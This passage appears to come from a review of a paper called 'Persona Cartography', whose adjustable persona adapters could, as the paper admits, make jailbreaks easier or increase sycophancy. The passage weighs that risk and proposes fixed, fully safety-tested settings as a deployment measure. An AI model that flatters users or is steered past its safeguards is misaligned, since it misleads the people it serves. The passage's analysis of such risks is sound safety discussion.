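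The same convenience helps people who want a less safe model. *Persona Cartography* acknowledges that its adapters could make jailbreaks easier or increase sycophancy, but considers the added risk small because anyone can already fine-tune the open models it used. That argument would not apply to a company that offered an adjustable λ to customers without access to the weights. The company could offer a few fixed settings instead of a continuous slider and run the full set of safety tests on each one.
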